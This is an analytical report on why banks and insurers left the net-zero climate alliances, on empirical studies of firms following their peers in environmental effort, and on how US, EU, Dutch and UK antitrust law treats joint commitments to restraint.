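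Members of the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance (NZIA) promised to bring the emissions of the businesses they insured to net zero by 2050, and members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA) promised the same for the businesses they financed. Both alliances belonged to a UN-backed umbrella group, the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero.

*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) calls the Net-Zero Banking Alliance one of the strictest climate initiatives for banks. A member had to set its first targets within 18 months, extend them to most of nine high-emission sectors within three years, and have an outside body check them within four years. But members reported their own progress, and the only clear penalty was removal for failing to report.

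### How the insurers left

Eight insurers founded the NZIA in 2021. By early 2023 it had nearly 30 members, which collected about 15 percent of the world's insurance premiums, according to ESG Today's *Insurers Exit Net Zero Insurance Alliance as U.S. Political Pressure Builds*. None of the members was American, but Republican politicians in the United States were warning financial companies that joining climate alliances might break the law.

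Munich Re left the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance on 31 March 2023, citing "material antitrust risks" (JD Supra). Zurich followed within days, and Hannover Re on 19 April. In Intelligent Insurer's *Another Big 4 reinsurer leaves Net-Zero alliance; sparks fears of further exits* (2023), analysts warned that many more members could leave. On 28 April, Dyson (2023) reported that three of the six remaining founders, including AXA, which chaired the alliance, were still committed to it, while the other three were less definite.

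Swiss Re left the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance on 22 May without giving a reason. Members were due to hold emergency talks on the alliance's future on 25 May. SCOR announced its exit at its annual meeting that day, and AXA and Allianz confirmed theirs that afternoon, according to Insurance Insider's *Axa and Allianz confirm exits from beleaguered Net-Zero Insurance Alliance*. QBE of Australia and Sompo of Japan had left by the next day. S&P Global reported that by 30 May, 14 insurers had left and 17 remained.

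AXA's exit looks most like a reaction to other insurers, because AXA had said it was committed less than four weeks earlier. But US political pressure was also growing in those weeks. One insurer, Beneva of Canada, joined the day after Hannover Re quit, though it had probably decided to join earlier.

### How the banks left

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance (NZBA) had more than 140 members at its peak and began to collapse after the US election of November 2024. The table combines news reports, mainly Argus Media's *US banks withdraw from global climate alliance* (2025), The Express Tribune's *Canadian banks quit global climate coalition* (2025) and Castanet's *Mark Carney-launched Net-Zero Banking Alliance votes to shut down*.

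| Date | Who left | Political events and changes to the alliance |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | | Donald Trump wins the US election. State attorneys general sue large asset managers over their climate policies |
| December 2024 | Goldman Sachs (6 December), then Wells Fargo, Citigroup and Bank of America | |
| January 2025 | Morgan Stanley (2 January) and JPMorgan (by 9 January), then all six large Canadian banks, four of them on 17 January | Trump takes office on 20 January |
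| Early 2025 | Macquarie of Australia, then Sumitomo Mitsui, Nomura and other Japanese banks | |
| April 2025 | | Members vote to loosen the climate requirements |
| July–August 2025 | HSBC and Barclays of the UK, UBS of Switzerland | On 27 August the steering group calls a vote on ending membership |
| October 2025 | | The alliance ceases operations on 3 October |

The US and Canadian exits alone cut the assets of participating banks by 22 percent, according to ABN AMRO's *What does the NZBA exodus tell us about banks' climate ambitions?*

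Most banks said little about why they left, and JPMorgan gave no reason. finews.asia's *Japan Joins Net-Zero Exodus* reports that Nomura said it was adapting to "evolving rules and economic backdrop" in different countries. UBS left after an annual review of its memberships. Marsh reports in *Net-Zero Banking Alliance formally winds down after Wall Street exodus* that most of the banks that left said they would keep their own climate targets.

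The banking alliance had repeatedly loosened its rules to keep its largest members. In 2022 US banks threatened to leave over strict limits on fossil fuels set by Race to Zero, the UN campaign that accredited the pledges. By February 2023 the alliance had dropped those requirements, and Triodos, a member that specializes in sustainable lending, said publicly that it was disappointed. Sustainable Investor's *Banking on Climate Action* describes how members voted in April 2025 to accept a wider range of routes to net zero. HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left within four months, so strict rules were probably not why they left.

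### Political pressure or other banks' exits

Political pressure could explain the US exits even if no bank copied another. All six banks faced the same state officials and the same incoming government, and they left within about five weeks of each other. Attorneys general from 19 Republican-led states had begun investigating large US banks in 2022, as Climate Home reports, but the banks stayed in the alliance for two more years. The November 2024 lawsuit treated asset managers' membership in net-zero groups as evidence of illegal collusion, according to TriplePundit's *As the Net-Zero Banking Alliance Fades Into History, Biodiversity Takes Center Stage*. Some members of Congress made similar allegations about the NZBA. A bank could avoid some of the risk by leaving, whether or not these claims had merit.

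The reasons for the Canadian exits are harder to determine. *As US banks leave net-zero, are Canadian banks close behind?*, in Benefits and Pensions Monitor, reports that after the US banks began to leave, Bank of Montreal's chief executive said it was still a member, adding "At least we are today". His bank and three others later announced their exits on the same day, three days before Trump took office. They may have been following the US banks, following each other or preparing for the new US government. All six large Canadian banks left in the same month, although they can't all have been equally exposed to US politics. This is weak evidence that they reacted to their peers, and six banks are a very small sample.

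Elsewhere, the order of exits roughly fits the idea that US pressure spread through banks' American business. In August 2025 an unnamed source told Bloomberg Tax that some EU banks with large US operations might leave because they feared being accused in the US of bias against oil (*Wall Street Sets Off Trans-Atlantic Exodus From Once-Feted Club*, 2025). Malaysia's CIMB, which sat on the steering group, planned to keep updating the alliance's guidance even after the alliance closed.

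Banks in the same country tend to watch each other as well as face similar political risks, so imitation and political pressure would both produce exits in national clusters. The delay between the election and the later exits doesn't prove that banks were reacting to each other, since a bank that reviews its memberships once a year will respond late to any shock. The insurers' exits came more than a year before the election, which shows that the election wasn't necessary for an alliance to collapse.

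The alliance's deadlines may also have mattered. A campaigner in Reccessary's *Banking alliance aimed at limiting fossil fuel investments collapses* argues that approaching deadlines for transition plans made banks nervous. The large Canadian banks had all joined in October 2021, so under the original rules they needed targets for most of the nine sectors by October 2024 and an outside check of their targets by October 2025. They left between those two dates. But the members that stayed had deadlines too, so deadlines alone can't explain the national pattern.

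Exits may also have made membership less attractive to the banks that remained. Hartanto et al. studied 102 listed banks and found that leaving had no significant effect, on average, on a bank's own share price. On several exit dates, however, the share prices of remaining members fell. In the 33/50 program, inspections shifted toward companies that had stayed out, but in the banks' case political attention could concentrate on the remaining members, which would give a selfish bank more reason to leave after its rivals had. The share prices are only weak evidence of this, because bad political news could have both prompted an exit and hurt the remaining members.

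### Whether members had changed their lending

Exits would be stronger evidence about reciprocity if members had been making sacrifices. Sastry and colleagues checked whether they had, using the European Central Bank's records of loans to companies in the euro area from 2018 to 2023. Of the 331 banking groups in the data, 34 had joined the NZBA. Members were larger than the other banks, averaging €446 billion in assets compared with about €30 billion, and had put a larger share of their worldwide lending into mining, oil and gas (1.39 percent compared with 0.47 percent).

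A bank's loans to steelmakers might fall because steelmakers want to borrow less, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. The main model has the form

log(lending) = bank–firm effect + firm–year effect + bank–year effect + β × (member after joining × firm in a sector the bank targets) + error

The firm–year effect removes changes in a company's overall demand for credit, and the bank–year effect removes changes in a bank's lending to all its borrowers. Suppose a member cuts its loans to a steelmaker by 5 percent after joining and leaves its loans to a retailer unchanged. If a non-member does the same with both companies, β is zero. It becomes negative only if the member cuts its lending to the steelmaker by more than the non-member does.

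The table converts the main estimates into percentages. Each compares members, or their borrowers, with others after the bank joined.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of joining | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to firms in sectors the bank targets | +1.2% | −2.7% to +5.2% |
| Loans to euro-area mining, oil and gas firms | −0.9% | −12.5% to +12.2% |
| Worldwide lending to mining, oil and gas | +17% | −4% to +43% |
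| Emissions of firms whose main lender joined | −1.4% | −7.2% to +4.7% |

Sastry and colleagues say they can rule out even moderate effects. The first row of the table supports this, but the range for borrowers' emissions includes a reduction of 7 percent, which would be considerable in about two years. The lending data end in 2023 and may also miss later changes, since banks set their first targets for 2030 and can't quickly withdraw long-term loans. But there is no sign that members had begun to change their lending. They were 3 percentage points more likely than other banks to begin lending to new firms in the sectors they had targeted, and they didn't significantly speed up their financing of renewable power projects.

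Members did seem to benefit from joining. Their overall rating for environmental and social performance rose by about 0.6 of a notch (a full notch is the step from AA to AAA). This comparison includes only members, so some of the rise may reflect a general improvement in banks' ratings.

Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks' Climate Commitments*, using data on 59 banking groups that together made nearly 40 percent of the world's syndicated loans (large loans shared among several lenders) between 2015 and 2022. All the banks moved away from high-emission industries, but those that had signed climate commitments moved no further than the rest. The main tests cover three older initiatives on responsible finance and disclosure, so they are only indirect evidence about the NZBA.

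By contrast, Kacperczyk and Peydró's *Carbon Emissions and the Bank Lending Channel* (2026) found, according to Hale and colleagues, that banks with climate commitments shifted credit from high-emission to low-emission firms. The firms that lost funding did not become more efficient in their emissions. The results may differ because Kacperczyk and Peydró compared individual firms, while Hale and colleagues measured emissions by industry and would miss a shift from a dirty steelmaker to a cleaner one.

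Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026), in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, found that founding members' shares fell by an average of 2 percent when they joined the NZBA, while later signings had no significant effect. The fall suggests that investors initially expected membership to be costly, but the founders all joined at the launch, so other news about banks at the time could have contributed. If investors did expect large sacrifices, the lending data suggest they were wrong. I would class NZBA membership as mostly symbolic, like joining Climate Challenge late.

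### Whether the leavers changed course

No study seems to have compared lending by banks that left with lending by similar banks that stayed. The world's largest banks committed $906 billion to fossil fuel companies in 2025, 8 percent more than in 2024, according to campaign groups cited in Common Dreams' *Voluntary Pledges 'Aren't Working,' Report Shows* (2026). But this total includes banks that never joined and banks that stayed to the end. Lending to oil and gas companies had also surged in 2024, when nearly all the banks that later left were still members.

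There is better evidence that some members that left weakened their policies. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs replaced their exclusions of coal and Arctic projects with case-by-case reviews. Royal Bank of Canada, Scotiabank and Wells Fargo withdrew their targets for particular sectors, as Asianet Newsable's *Major Banks Scale Back Climate Pledges* (2026) reports. However, the other five large US banks still had their net-zero commitments in March 2025, after leaving the alliance, according to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. Target-setting had also been declining since a peak in 2022 and 2023, so the retreat may have begun before the exits.

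European banks score best in the same 2026 assessment, partly because EU law requires them to disclose the emissions they finance. Their scores are therefore weak evidence that staying in the alliance made banks keep their promises.

### Leaving without reducing effort

In the laboratory game, a player who contributes nothing can't respond to others by contributing less. Many banks may have been in a similar position. Suppose a bank lent $10 billion to oil companies before it joined, while it was a member and after it left. It may well have left because its rivals did, but its contribution to reducing emissions did not change. Even proof that the Canadian banks were following the US banks would show only that their membership depended on what the US banks did. It would be very little evidence of whether they would make a costly effort because others did.

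Staying in the alliance came to carry political and legal risk. A bank might have been willing to share that risk with other members but not to bear it alone. That could be reciprocity, but a purely self-interested bank would also prefer not to be the only member politicians could sue.

At least two banks left for a different reason. The Japan Times (2024) reports that GLS, a German bank and founding member of the NZBA, left in 2023 because other members were still financing fossil fuels. Triodos complained publicly about the same thing in February 2023 and left in 2025, objecting that the April vote had weakened the alliance's climate requirements. Both banks seem to have reacted to how little other members were willing to do, but a conditional cooperator would have reacted by reducing its own effort, and a bank that objects to fossil fuels has little reason to start financing them because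 its peers do.

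## Studies of whether firms follow their peers

When six Canadian banks leave an alliance in the same month, the dates alone can't show whether they were following each other or avoiding the same political risk. Studies of hundreds or thousands of firms can better distinguish between such explanations, especially when an outside event changes how some firms' peers behave but not how other firms' peers behave. Several studies find that firms respond to their peers. But the best evidence is about initiatives that firms can advertise and techniques they can learn. Very little of it is about joining a program or making a costly effort because others do.

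### Few estimates of joining

Very few studies seem to have estimated how much a firm's decision to join a voluntary program depends on its rivals' decisions. The closest estimate is the association in Responsible Care between a plant's membership and participation in its branch of the industry. The Japanese survey's estimate of peer pressure was very imprecise, so there is a similar gap for climate targets.

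There is some qualitative evidence on certification under ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. Sharkey and Bromley's *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (2015) describes a study by Kollman and Prakash (2002), who found that industry associations and regional chambers of commerce influenced whether British, German and American firms sought certification. It also cites Bansal and Roth (2000), who found that firms "going green" mainly imitated their peers. However, Bansal and Roth add that firms close to one another usually faced the same regulations and social norms, which could make them behave alike without imitation.

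### A close vote at a rival company

The best design in this literature uses shareholder votes at American companies on proposals asking management to do more for the environment, employees or the local community. A company where a proposal passes with 51 percent support may hardly differ from one where a proposal fails with 49 percent. Cao, Liang and Zhan (2019), in *Peer effects of corporate social responsibility*, compared the rivals of companies where a proposal narrowly passed with the rivals of companies where one narrowly failed.

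In May 2010, for example, a proposal on greenhouse gases passed at the electric utility IDACORP with 51.2 percent of the vote, while one on carbon dioxide failed at the coal producer Massey Energy with 45.6 percent. If companies follow their rivals, over many such votes the rivals of companies where a proposal passed should do more in the following year than the rivals of companies where one failed.

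Cao, Liang and Zhan's earlier draft covers 1,407 votes between 1997 and 2011 and 3,452 rival companies. Two companies count as rivals if they describe their products in similar words in their annual reports. The basic model is

score = α + β × (vote share − 50%) + ρ × passed + error

where "score" is a rival's social responsibility rating in the year after the vote, and "passed" is 1 if the proposal passed and 0 if it failed. The β term absorbs any gradual relationship between vote shares and rivals' ratings, so ρ measures the jump at 50 percent.

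The estimated jump is 0.16, more than a third of the standard deviation of the ratings. The ratings come from KLD, a research firm that counts a company's environmental strengths, such as a recycling program, and concerns, such as heavy emissions. One more of KLD's seven kinds of strength would add about 0.14 to a company's score, so the average rival gained the equivalent of roughly one strength. Rivals also tended to improve in the area the proposal covered, while similar companies in other markets showed no significant change. Shared national pressure would not easily produce that pattern.

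However, the main estimate treats any vote within 15.6 points of the threshold as close, so a proposal with 35 percent support counts as a near miss. Only 135 votes fall in this range, and most failed. Judging by the number of rivals in the draft's balance tests, perhaps only 20 to 30 proposals passed. The estimate stays significant when Cao and colleagues halve the range, but an estimate based on so few votes could easily be too large.

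The results also don't clearly show that companies made a costly effort. Strengths rose after a rival's proposal passed, but concerns did not fall significantly. A company can earn a strength by publishing a substantial environmental report, but it would have to pollute less to remove a concern about its emissions.

Rivals responded even to proposals that passed but that the company never carried out, though more strongly to those it did. A conditional cooperator would have no reason to respond to a proposal the company didn't carry out. Rivals' managers may instead have seen the vote as a warning that their own shareholders might do the same. When votes are close, it is nearly random which company's proposal passes, but this doesn't establish whether rivals are reacting to what the company does or to how its shareholders voted.

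Cao and colleagues changed their explanation of why firms copy their competitors between the draft and the published version. In the draft, competitors' share prices fell by 0.58 percent relative to those of the comparison group over the three days around a vote that passed, while the share prices of companies in an alliance with the voting firm rose by 1.17 percent. They concluded that competitors were mostly copying one another without considering whether it would benefit them. In the published version, they emphasize that prices fell most for rivals that would find it hard to catch up, and they interpret the copying as a strategic response to competition. Neither version attributes the copying to reciprocity. The effect appeared mainly where competition was strongest, which fits a competitive motive well, although a conditional cooperator would also watch its closest rivals most carefully.

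### Learning from others in the industry

If firms copy their peers' techniques rather than their commitments, their behavior should depend more on what their peers know than on what they have promised. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, American states began offering factories free advice on preventing pollution. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, checked whether the advice also reached factories in other states, using data on 6,486 plants that reported their toxic releases every year from 1988 to 2003.

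They measured each plant's exposure as the share of out-of-state plants in its industry that were in states with an advice program. If an industry has 100 plants outside Ohio and 60 are in such states, an Ohio plant in that industry has an exposure of 0.6. A second measure counts only plants in bordering states, which lets them compare knowledge that spreads through an industry with knowledge that spreads between neighbors.

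A state's own program cut releases by 11 to 15 percent. Exposure through the industry also reduced releases considerably, and by much more than exposure through neighboring states. The industry effect was nearly twice as large in states that adopted their own programs late, where plants had more to learn from elsewhere, and it faded over time. These results are consistent with learning. Bui and Kapon's measure doesn't depend on how much other plants cut their pollution, so it gives no direct evidence of reciprocity.

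The main weakness is that exposure varied little. By May 1991, 48 states had some kind of program, and only one state adopted a program after 1992. The industries are also very broad, with drugs, paint and fertilizer all counted as chemicals. Another change that affected some of these industries in the early 1990s could therefore look like a spillover. Bui and Kapon reduce this risk by repeating the analysis without chemicals regulated under the Clean Air Act, which include all 17 chemicals in 33/50.

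Bi, Deltas and Khanna (2011), in *Adoption of Pollution Prevention*, come closest to testing whether firms follow their peers out of learning or reciprocity. They studied 6,974 plants eligible for 33/50 between 1991 and 1995 and counted the prevention techniques each plant adopted. Their model includes the earlier experience of a plant's peers with such techniques and the share of nearby plants that took part in the program. Plants learned from peers in their own industry, but the share of nearby participants had no significant effect on how many techniques a plant adopted.

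Reciprocity predicts the opposite, since the participants were the ones who had publicly promised to contribute. I don't treat this as a refutation, because nearby participants may not have been competitors and a plant's managers may not have known who the participants were. An insignificant estimate is also consistent with a modest effect.

In *Does Peer Adoption Increase the Diffusion of Pollution Prevention Practices?*, Bi, Mullally and Gaonkar (2021) applied instrumental variables to the same federal records of toxic releases. They found that a plant adopted more prevention practices when other plants with the same owner did. The effect was stronger in small firms and in firms whose plants resembled each other.

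The sibling effect is weak evidence about rivals, since one owner pays for all the plants and can tell them what to do. But it suggests that companies transfer lessons from a cleanup at one plant to another. That weakens Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study of Responsible Care, which assumes they don't.

### More scrutiny of peers

Firms may also respond when outsiders start watching their peers. KLD extended its ratings to about the 1,000 largest listed American companies in 2001 and the next 2,000 in 2003. It chose them by size rather than by environmental record. Sharkey and Bromley used this expansion to study the toxic emissions of 252 firms between 2000 and 2004, defining rivals by the wording of their product descriptions, as Cao and colleagues did. In simplified form, their model is

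log(emissions) = firm effect + time trend + a × rated + b × peers rated + c × (rated × peers rated) + controls

Here "rated" is 1 if KLD rates the firm and "peers rated" is the percentage of its rivals that KLD rates. The effect of having more rated rivals is *b* for an unrated firm and *b + c* for a rated one. The full model has separate terms for firms with poor ratings.

Firms with more rated rivals often had lower emissions, though this depended on the firm's own rating and on competition and regulation in its market. Emissions measure effort better than ratings do, but reducing them wasn't always costly. One electronics company reduced its lead emissions by replacing a plating bath every 24 months instead of every 18, which presumably saved money.

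Reciprocity is an unlikely explanation because the estimates control for the rivals' own emissions, so they compare firms whose rivals polluted about equally but differed in how likely they were to be rated. An unrated firm may have expected KLD to rate it next, or may have wanted to look no worse than rivals that investors could now compare.

The model also uses a single straight-line time trend, so a recession or other national change could distort the estimates if it coincided with the jumps in the share of rated rivals that nearly every firm saw after 2001 and 2003. Sharkey and Bromley acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effects of ratings, peers and market conditions without random assignment.

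Scrutiny can also come from neighbors. Cho, Kim and Yang's *Governance Externalities of Climate-Related Disclosures* (2021) defines a firm's peers as other firms, in any industry, with plants in the same county. Using 6,304 yearly plant records from 2010 to 2019, the study found that plants cut their greenhouse gas emissions after another firm in the county began publishing climate information. The effect was stronger in richer and better-educated counties, and it also appeared among private companies, which don't face stock market pressure.

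The same firms' plants in other counties didn't change. A head office that wanted to match the disclosing firm's effort could have done so at any of its plants, so the pattern fits local pressure better than reciprocity. But the disclosures were voluntary, and something else in the county may have caused both the disclosure and the cuts, such as, in Cho and colleagues' example, an environmentally minded politician winning a local election. They found no decline before the disclosure, which makes a common cause less likely but doesn't rule it out.

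This result is compatible with Bui and Kapon's finding that proximity matters little, because technical knowledge may spread through an industry while public attention spreads through a town.

### Whether firms also cut back

Suppose a company and its rivals each spend $10 million a year on safety. The rivals raise their spending to $14 million, and the company raises its own to $12 million. Later the rivals return to $10 million. The company should stay at $12 million if it had learned from them that the extra work was worthwhile, but cut back if it was reciprocating.

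A company would also cut back after its rivals did if it only wanted to avoid standing out, or if it had been competing for safety-minded customers. The test can therefore provide evidence against learning without establishing reciprocity. It doesn't entirely rule out learning either, because a company may take its rivals' retreat as a sign that the work doesn't pay.

This test isn't possible in most of the studies, because they use only events that push firms to do more. Shareholders voted on doing more, states started programs, KLD added companies, and firms began to disclose. Close votes on proposals to abandon an environmental policy would provide the missing comparison, if there were enough of them.

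The main exception is *Social Networks and Corporate Environmental Policy* (2024), a working paper on 1,400 American companies between 2009 and 2019. It counts companies as peers if their directors know each other through work, education, clubs or charities. Peers' environmental ratings were 2.8 percent more similar for each additional type of connection, and the results for carbon emissions were consistent with this. When a director who connected two companies died, the companies' policies diverged more than after the death of an unconnected director. This is fairly good evidence that the connections affect policy, since friendships between like-minded directors can't explain why the divergence followed the death.

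The paper then examines what happened after connected companies received bad environmental news. On average, a company's own environmental policy got worse, but it worsened only after low-severity news and improved after high-severity news. The results for environmental penalties were similar. Reciprocity predicts the average decline, which learning better techniques can't explain, but the improvement after high-severity news seems harder to square with reciprocity.

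A conditional cooperator should react most strongly to the worst behavior, so reciprocity doesn't fit this reversal. Deterrence fits better, because directors may try something minor after seeing a peer get away with it, but they become more careful after seeing a peer suffer the consequences of a disaster. Sharkey and Bromley cite similar evidence from Shimshack and Ward (2005), who found that fining a few firms for water pollution reduced pollution across the state by giving the regulator a reputation for strictness.

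The evidence on bad news is weaker than the evidence from directors' deaths. Bad news doesn't arrive at random, and connected companies may have been struggling with the same market or lax regulator. A severe scandal may also bring inspectors to connected companies, which could hide a tendency to match the other company's lower effort.

The table sorts the studies by outcome and rates how well each separates peer influence from shared pressure. A strong rating doesn't mean that a study shows why firms followed their peers.

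| Outcome | Study | Peers | Strength of identification | What the pattern fits best | Tests for cutbacks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining a program | Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | Plants in the same branch | Weak: an association, perhaps partly mechanical | Unclear | No |
| Setting a climate target | Wakabayashi and Arimura | Other Japanese companies | Weak: a survey measure with a wide range | Unclear | No |
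| Initiatives and reporting | Cao and colleagues | Product-market rivals | Strong in design, but few passing votes | Competition or conformity | No |
| Environmental ratings | *Social Networks and Corporate Environmental Policy* | Companies with connected directors | Moderate for similarity, weak for the response to bad news | Conformity and deterrence | Yes |
| Prevention techniques | Bi, Deltas and Khanna | Plants in the same industry or area | Moderate to weak | Learning | No |
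| Prevention techniques | Bi, Mullally and Gaonkar | Plants with the same owner | Moderate, but not about rivals | Learning or central management | No |
| Toxic releases | Bui and Kapon | Plants in the same industry | Moderate: state program dates, with little later variation | Learning | No |
| Toxic releases | Sharkey and Bromley | Product-market rivals | Moderate: ratings expanded by company size | Competition or fear of a bad rating | No |
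| Greenhouse gas emissions | Cho and colleagues | Firms in the same county | Moderate: disclosure was voluntary | Local scrutiny | No |

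## Antitrust law and joint commitments to restraint

Studies of firms rarely find a company making a costly effort on condition that its rivals do the same. One reason may be that competitors who propose such a deal to each other risk breaking the law. Suppose three companies sell a profitable but dangerous product. Each would withdraw it if the other two did, but none wants to go first and lose its customers. They could sign an agreement to withdraw it together, but a competition authority might treat this simply as rivals agreeing to sell less.

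### What American courts ask

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But courts treat a few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal per se, which means that they don't consider any justification. The three companies could therefore lose their case without the court considering whether the product was dangerous.

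The rule of reason might not protect them either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defense because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and judges can't decide otherwise for one profession.

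Companies can still defend joint safety work by showing that it helps competition. A common safety test, for example, may let buyers compare brands they couldn't compare before. But the three companies want an agreement because competition keeps a dangerous product on the market, which is very close to the argument the engineers lost.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. A company that withdraws a product after seeing a rival do so has not made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a lawsuit must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just parallel behavior. Conditional cooperation is therefore legal as long as firms only watch each other and respond.

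A firm takes a greater antitrust risk when it announces that its restraint depends on its rivals' restraint. In 2004 Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, told investors on a conference call that it would raise its prices, but would go back to cutting them if its rival didn't follow. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. The case was about prices, but a company that publicly offers to hold back a product if its rivals do is making the same kind of offer.

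### Carmakers and clean air

In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring since 1953 to delay pollution controls. The companies had shared their patents on the controls without charging royalties, which they said would solve the smog problem faster. But having to share inventions with rivals left each company with little to gain from developing a better device. The government also alleged that the companies had agreed on when to install the controls, so that none would get ahead of the others. The companies settled that year without admitting guilt.

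Fifty years later, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to keep reducing the emissions of their new cars, while the federal government was planning to loosen its standards. The Justice Department opened an inquiry into whether the four had made an illegal agreement, but closed it in February 2020 without bringing a case. One of the department's lawyers later told Congress that the inquiry had been politically motivated, which the department's leadership denied.

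The 1969 case concerned an alleged agreement to do less about pollution, and the 2019 inquiry concerned one to do more. An agreement to build cleaner cars can also restrict competition, since those cars can cost more, so this difference would not settle the legal question. It probably mattered more that the four companies had made their commitments to a regulator. If each had reached its own deal with California, there might have been no agreement between rivals. Neither case sets much of a precedent, since the first ended in a settlement and the second never reached a court.

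Accusations of joint delay can also fail. In September 2026, a federal judge dismissed Michigan's claim that oil companies had conspired for decades to slow the move to renewable energy, ruling that the allegations didn't amount to valid antitrust claims (Goldberg, 2026, *Oil Cos. Escape Mich. Climate Change Antitrust Suit*).

### The coal case against asset managers

*Texas v. BlackRock*, which Republican attorneys general filed against large asset managers in November 2024, tests whether investors can break antitrust law by pursuing a climate goal together. The states accuse the managers of driving up coal prices by pressing producers to cut output to meet emission targets (Perlman, 2026, *Texas Utility Commission Looks To Quash Coal Subpoena*). The managers held shares in several competing coal companies, so on the states' theory they could restrict the whole industry's output even if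 the producers never spoke to each other.

In August 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed. By 2 November 2026 BlackRock and State Street had narrowed the suit, but the judge had kept claims by Iowa and Nebraska on behalf of their electricity consumers (Jarvis 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*). No court has found that the managers did what the states allege. But two years of litigation are expensive even for a defendant that eventually wins, which makes it easier to understand why Munich Re cited antitrust risk when it left the insurers' alliance.

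### The European exemption

European law is more open to environmental arguments. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but Article 101(3) exempts those that meet four conditions. The standard environmental example is a 1999 decision by the European Commission on CECED, an association of appliance makers. Its members, which sold more than 90 percent of Europe's washing machines, agreed to stop making and importing the least efficient models. This took some cheap machines off the market, so it clearly restricted competition. The Commission nevertheless allowed it:

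- The agreement has to improve production or promote technical or economic progress. More efficient machines would use less electricity and reduce pollution from power stations.
- Consumers have to get a fair share of the benefit. The Commission estimated that buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, depending on how often they washed and what they paid for power. It put the environmental benefits to society at more than seven times the extra cost of the machines.
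- The restriction has to be indispensable. The Commission doubted that information campaigns or a looser industry target would work as well.
- The agreement must not eliminate competition. Producers still competed on price, brand and performance.

A manufacturer that was alone in dropping its cheapest machines would have lost buyers to companies that kept theirs, so the agreement let each one drop them on condition that the others did too. It also helped that most buyers saved money overall, even without counting the benefit of cleaner air.

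The Commission reached the opposite result in 2021 with BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group. Their engineers had met for years to discuss systems for cleaning diesel exhaust, and the companies had assured each other that none would clean its exhaust better than the law required, although the technology made this possible. The Commission objected to these assurances, but not to the companies' work on common technical standards. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The others paid about $1 billion, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*.

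In 2023 the European Commission added a chapter on sustainability to its guidelines on agreements between competitors. A sustainability standard is unlikely to raise competition concerns if it meets six conditions. Any competitor must be able to help write it, none can be forced to adopt it, and participants must be free to exceed it. They must also avoid exchanging unnecessary sensitive information and give outsiders access to the result. Finally, the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality unless the participants' combined market share is 20 percent or less. Companies that choose to adopt the standard can make it binding on themselves, which gives them more power over participants that don't comply than Responsible Care's founders thought they had.

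Agreements that don't satisfy these terms still have to meet the four conditions. The guidelines let companies count benefits to society, but only if the people who benefit largely overlap with the people who buy the product. For example, cleaner air may count in favor of an agreement that makes fuel more expensive, because drivers breathe that air, but cleaner water where a shirt's cotton is grown generally doesn't count if the shirt's buyers live in a distant country.

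### When the benefits fall short

The Dutch competition authority rejected two agreements after comparing their costs and benefits. One was a plan by power companies to close five coal plants from the 1980s, which it examined in 2013. It estimated that higher electricity prices would cost consumers about €75 million a year, while cleaner air would be worth only about €30 million. The authority assigned no value to the CO2 reductions, because Europe's emissions trading system capped total emissions and other companies could use the permits the plants no longer needed. The Dutch government later closed the plants by setting minimum efficiency requirements.

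The other plan, called the Chicken of Tomorrow, would have replaced the standard chicken in Dutch supermarkets with birds raised under better conditions. The authority found in 2015 that consumers were willing to pay 82 cents more per kilogram for the improvements, which would cost €1.46 per kilogram. In 2020 it reported that supermarkets had since individually gone beyond the planned standard. They may still have been following each other, but they evidently didn't need a binding promise from their rivals.

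Britain's competition authority went further than the Commission in its 2023 guidance on environmental agreements. For agreements that fight climate change, companies can count the benefits to all British consumers, not just to those who buy the product. An agreement that costs buyers £75 million and brings them £30 million in climate benefits would normally fail this part of the test, but it can pass if it also brings £100 million in benefits to the rest of the country. Companies can also show the authority a plan in advance, and it won't fine them over the plan if they were open about it and the authority raised no concerns.

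### Safer designs and what they give up

An agreement usually carries more legal risk the more it lets firms punish a shirker. The table applies the American cases to the main ways of organizing joint restraint.

| Design | Legal risk | What happens to a shirker |
|---|---|---|
| Each company makes its own pledge | Low, if the companies don't negotiate the terms or timing together | Others can criticize it or drop their own pledges |
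| A standard open to all | Fairly low, but higher if the standard limits output or keeps competitors out | It can lose its certificate, and customers or insurers may then avoid it |
| Each company hires the same independent auditor | Moderate, if one company's failure restricts another | The auditor can report it or enforce its contract |
| The companies agree to hold back and set penalties | High | The others can punish it directly, but courts may refuse to enforce the agreement |
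| An exemption for the agreement | Low within its limits | The members can punish it as far as the exemption allows |
| A government mandate | Very low for companies that comply | The government can fine it or stop its work |

Private punishment can itself violate antitrust law. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. They monitored the shops and fined members that broke the rules. The Supreme Court ruled the scheme illegal and objected to a private group setting up its own tribunals. Trade associations can still expel members in some circumstances, but a chemical association that organized a boycott of polluters would run a serious risk of breaking the law.

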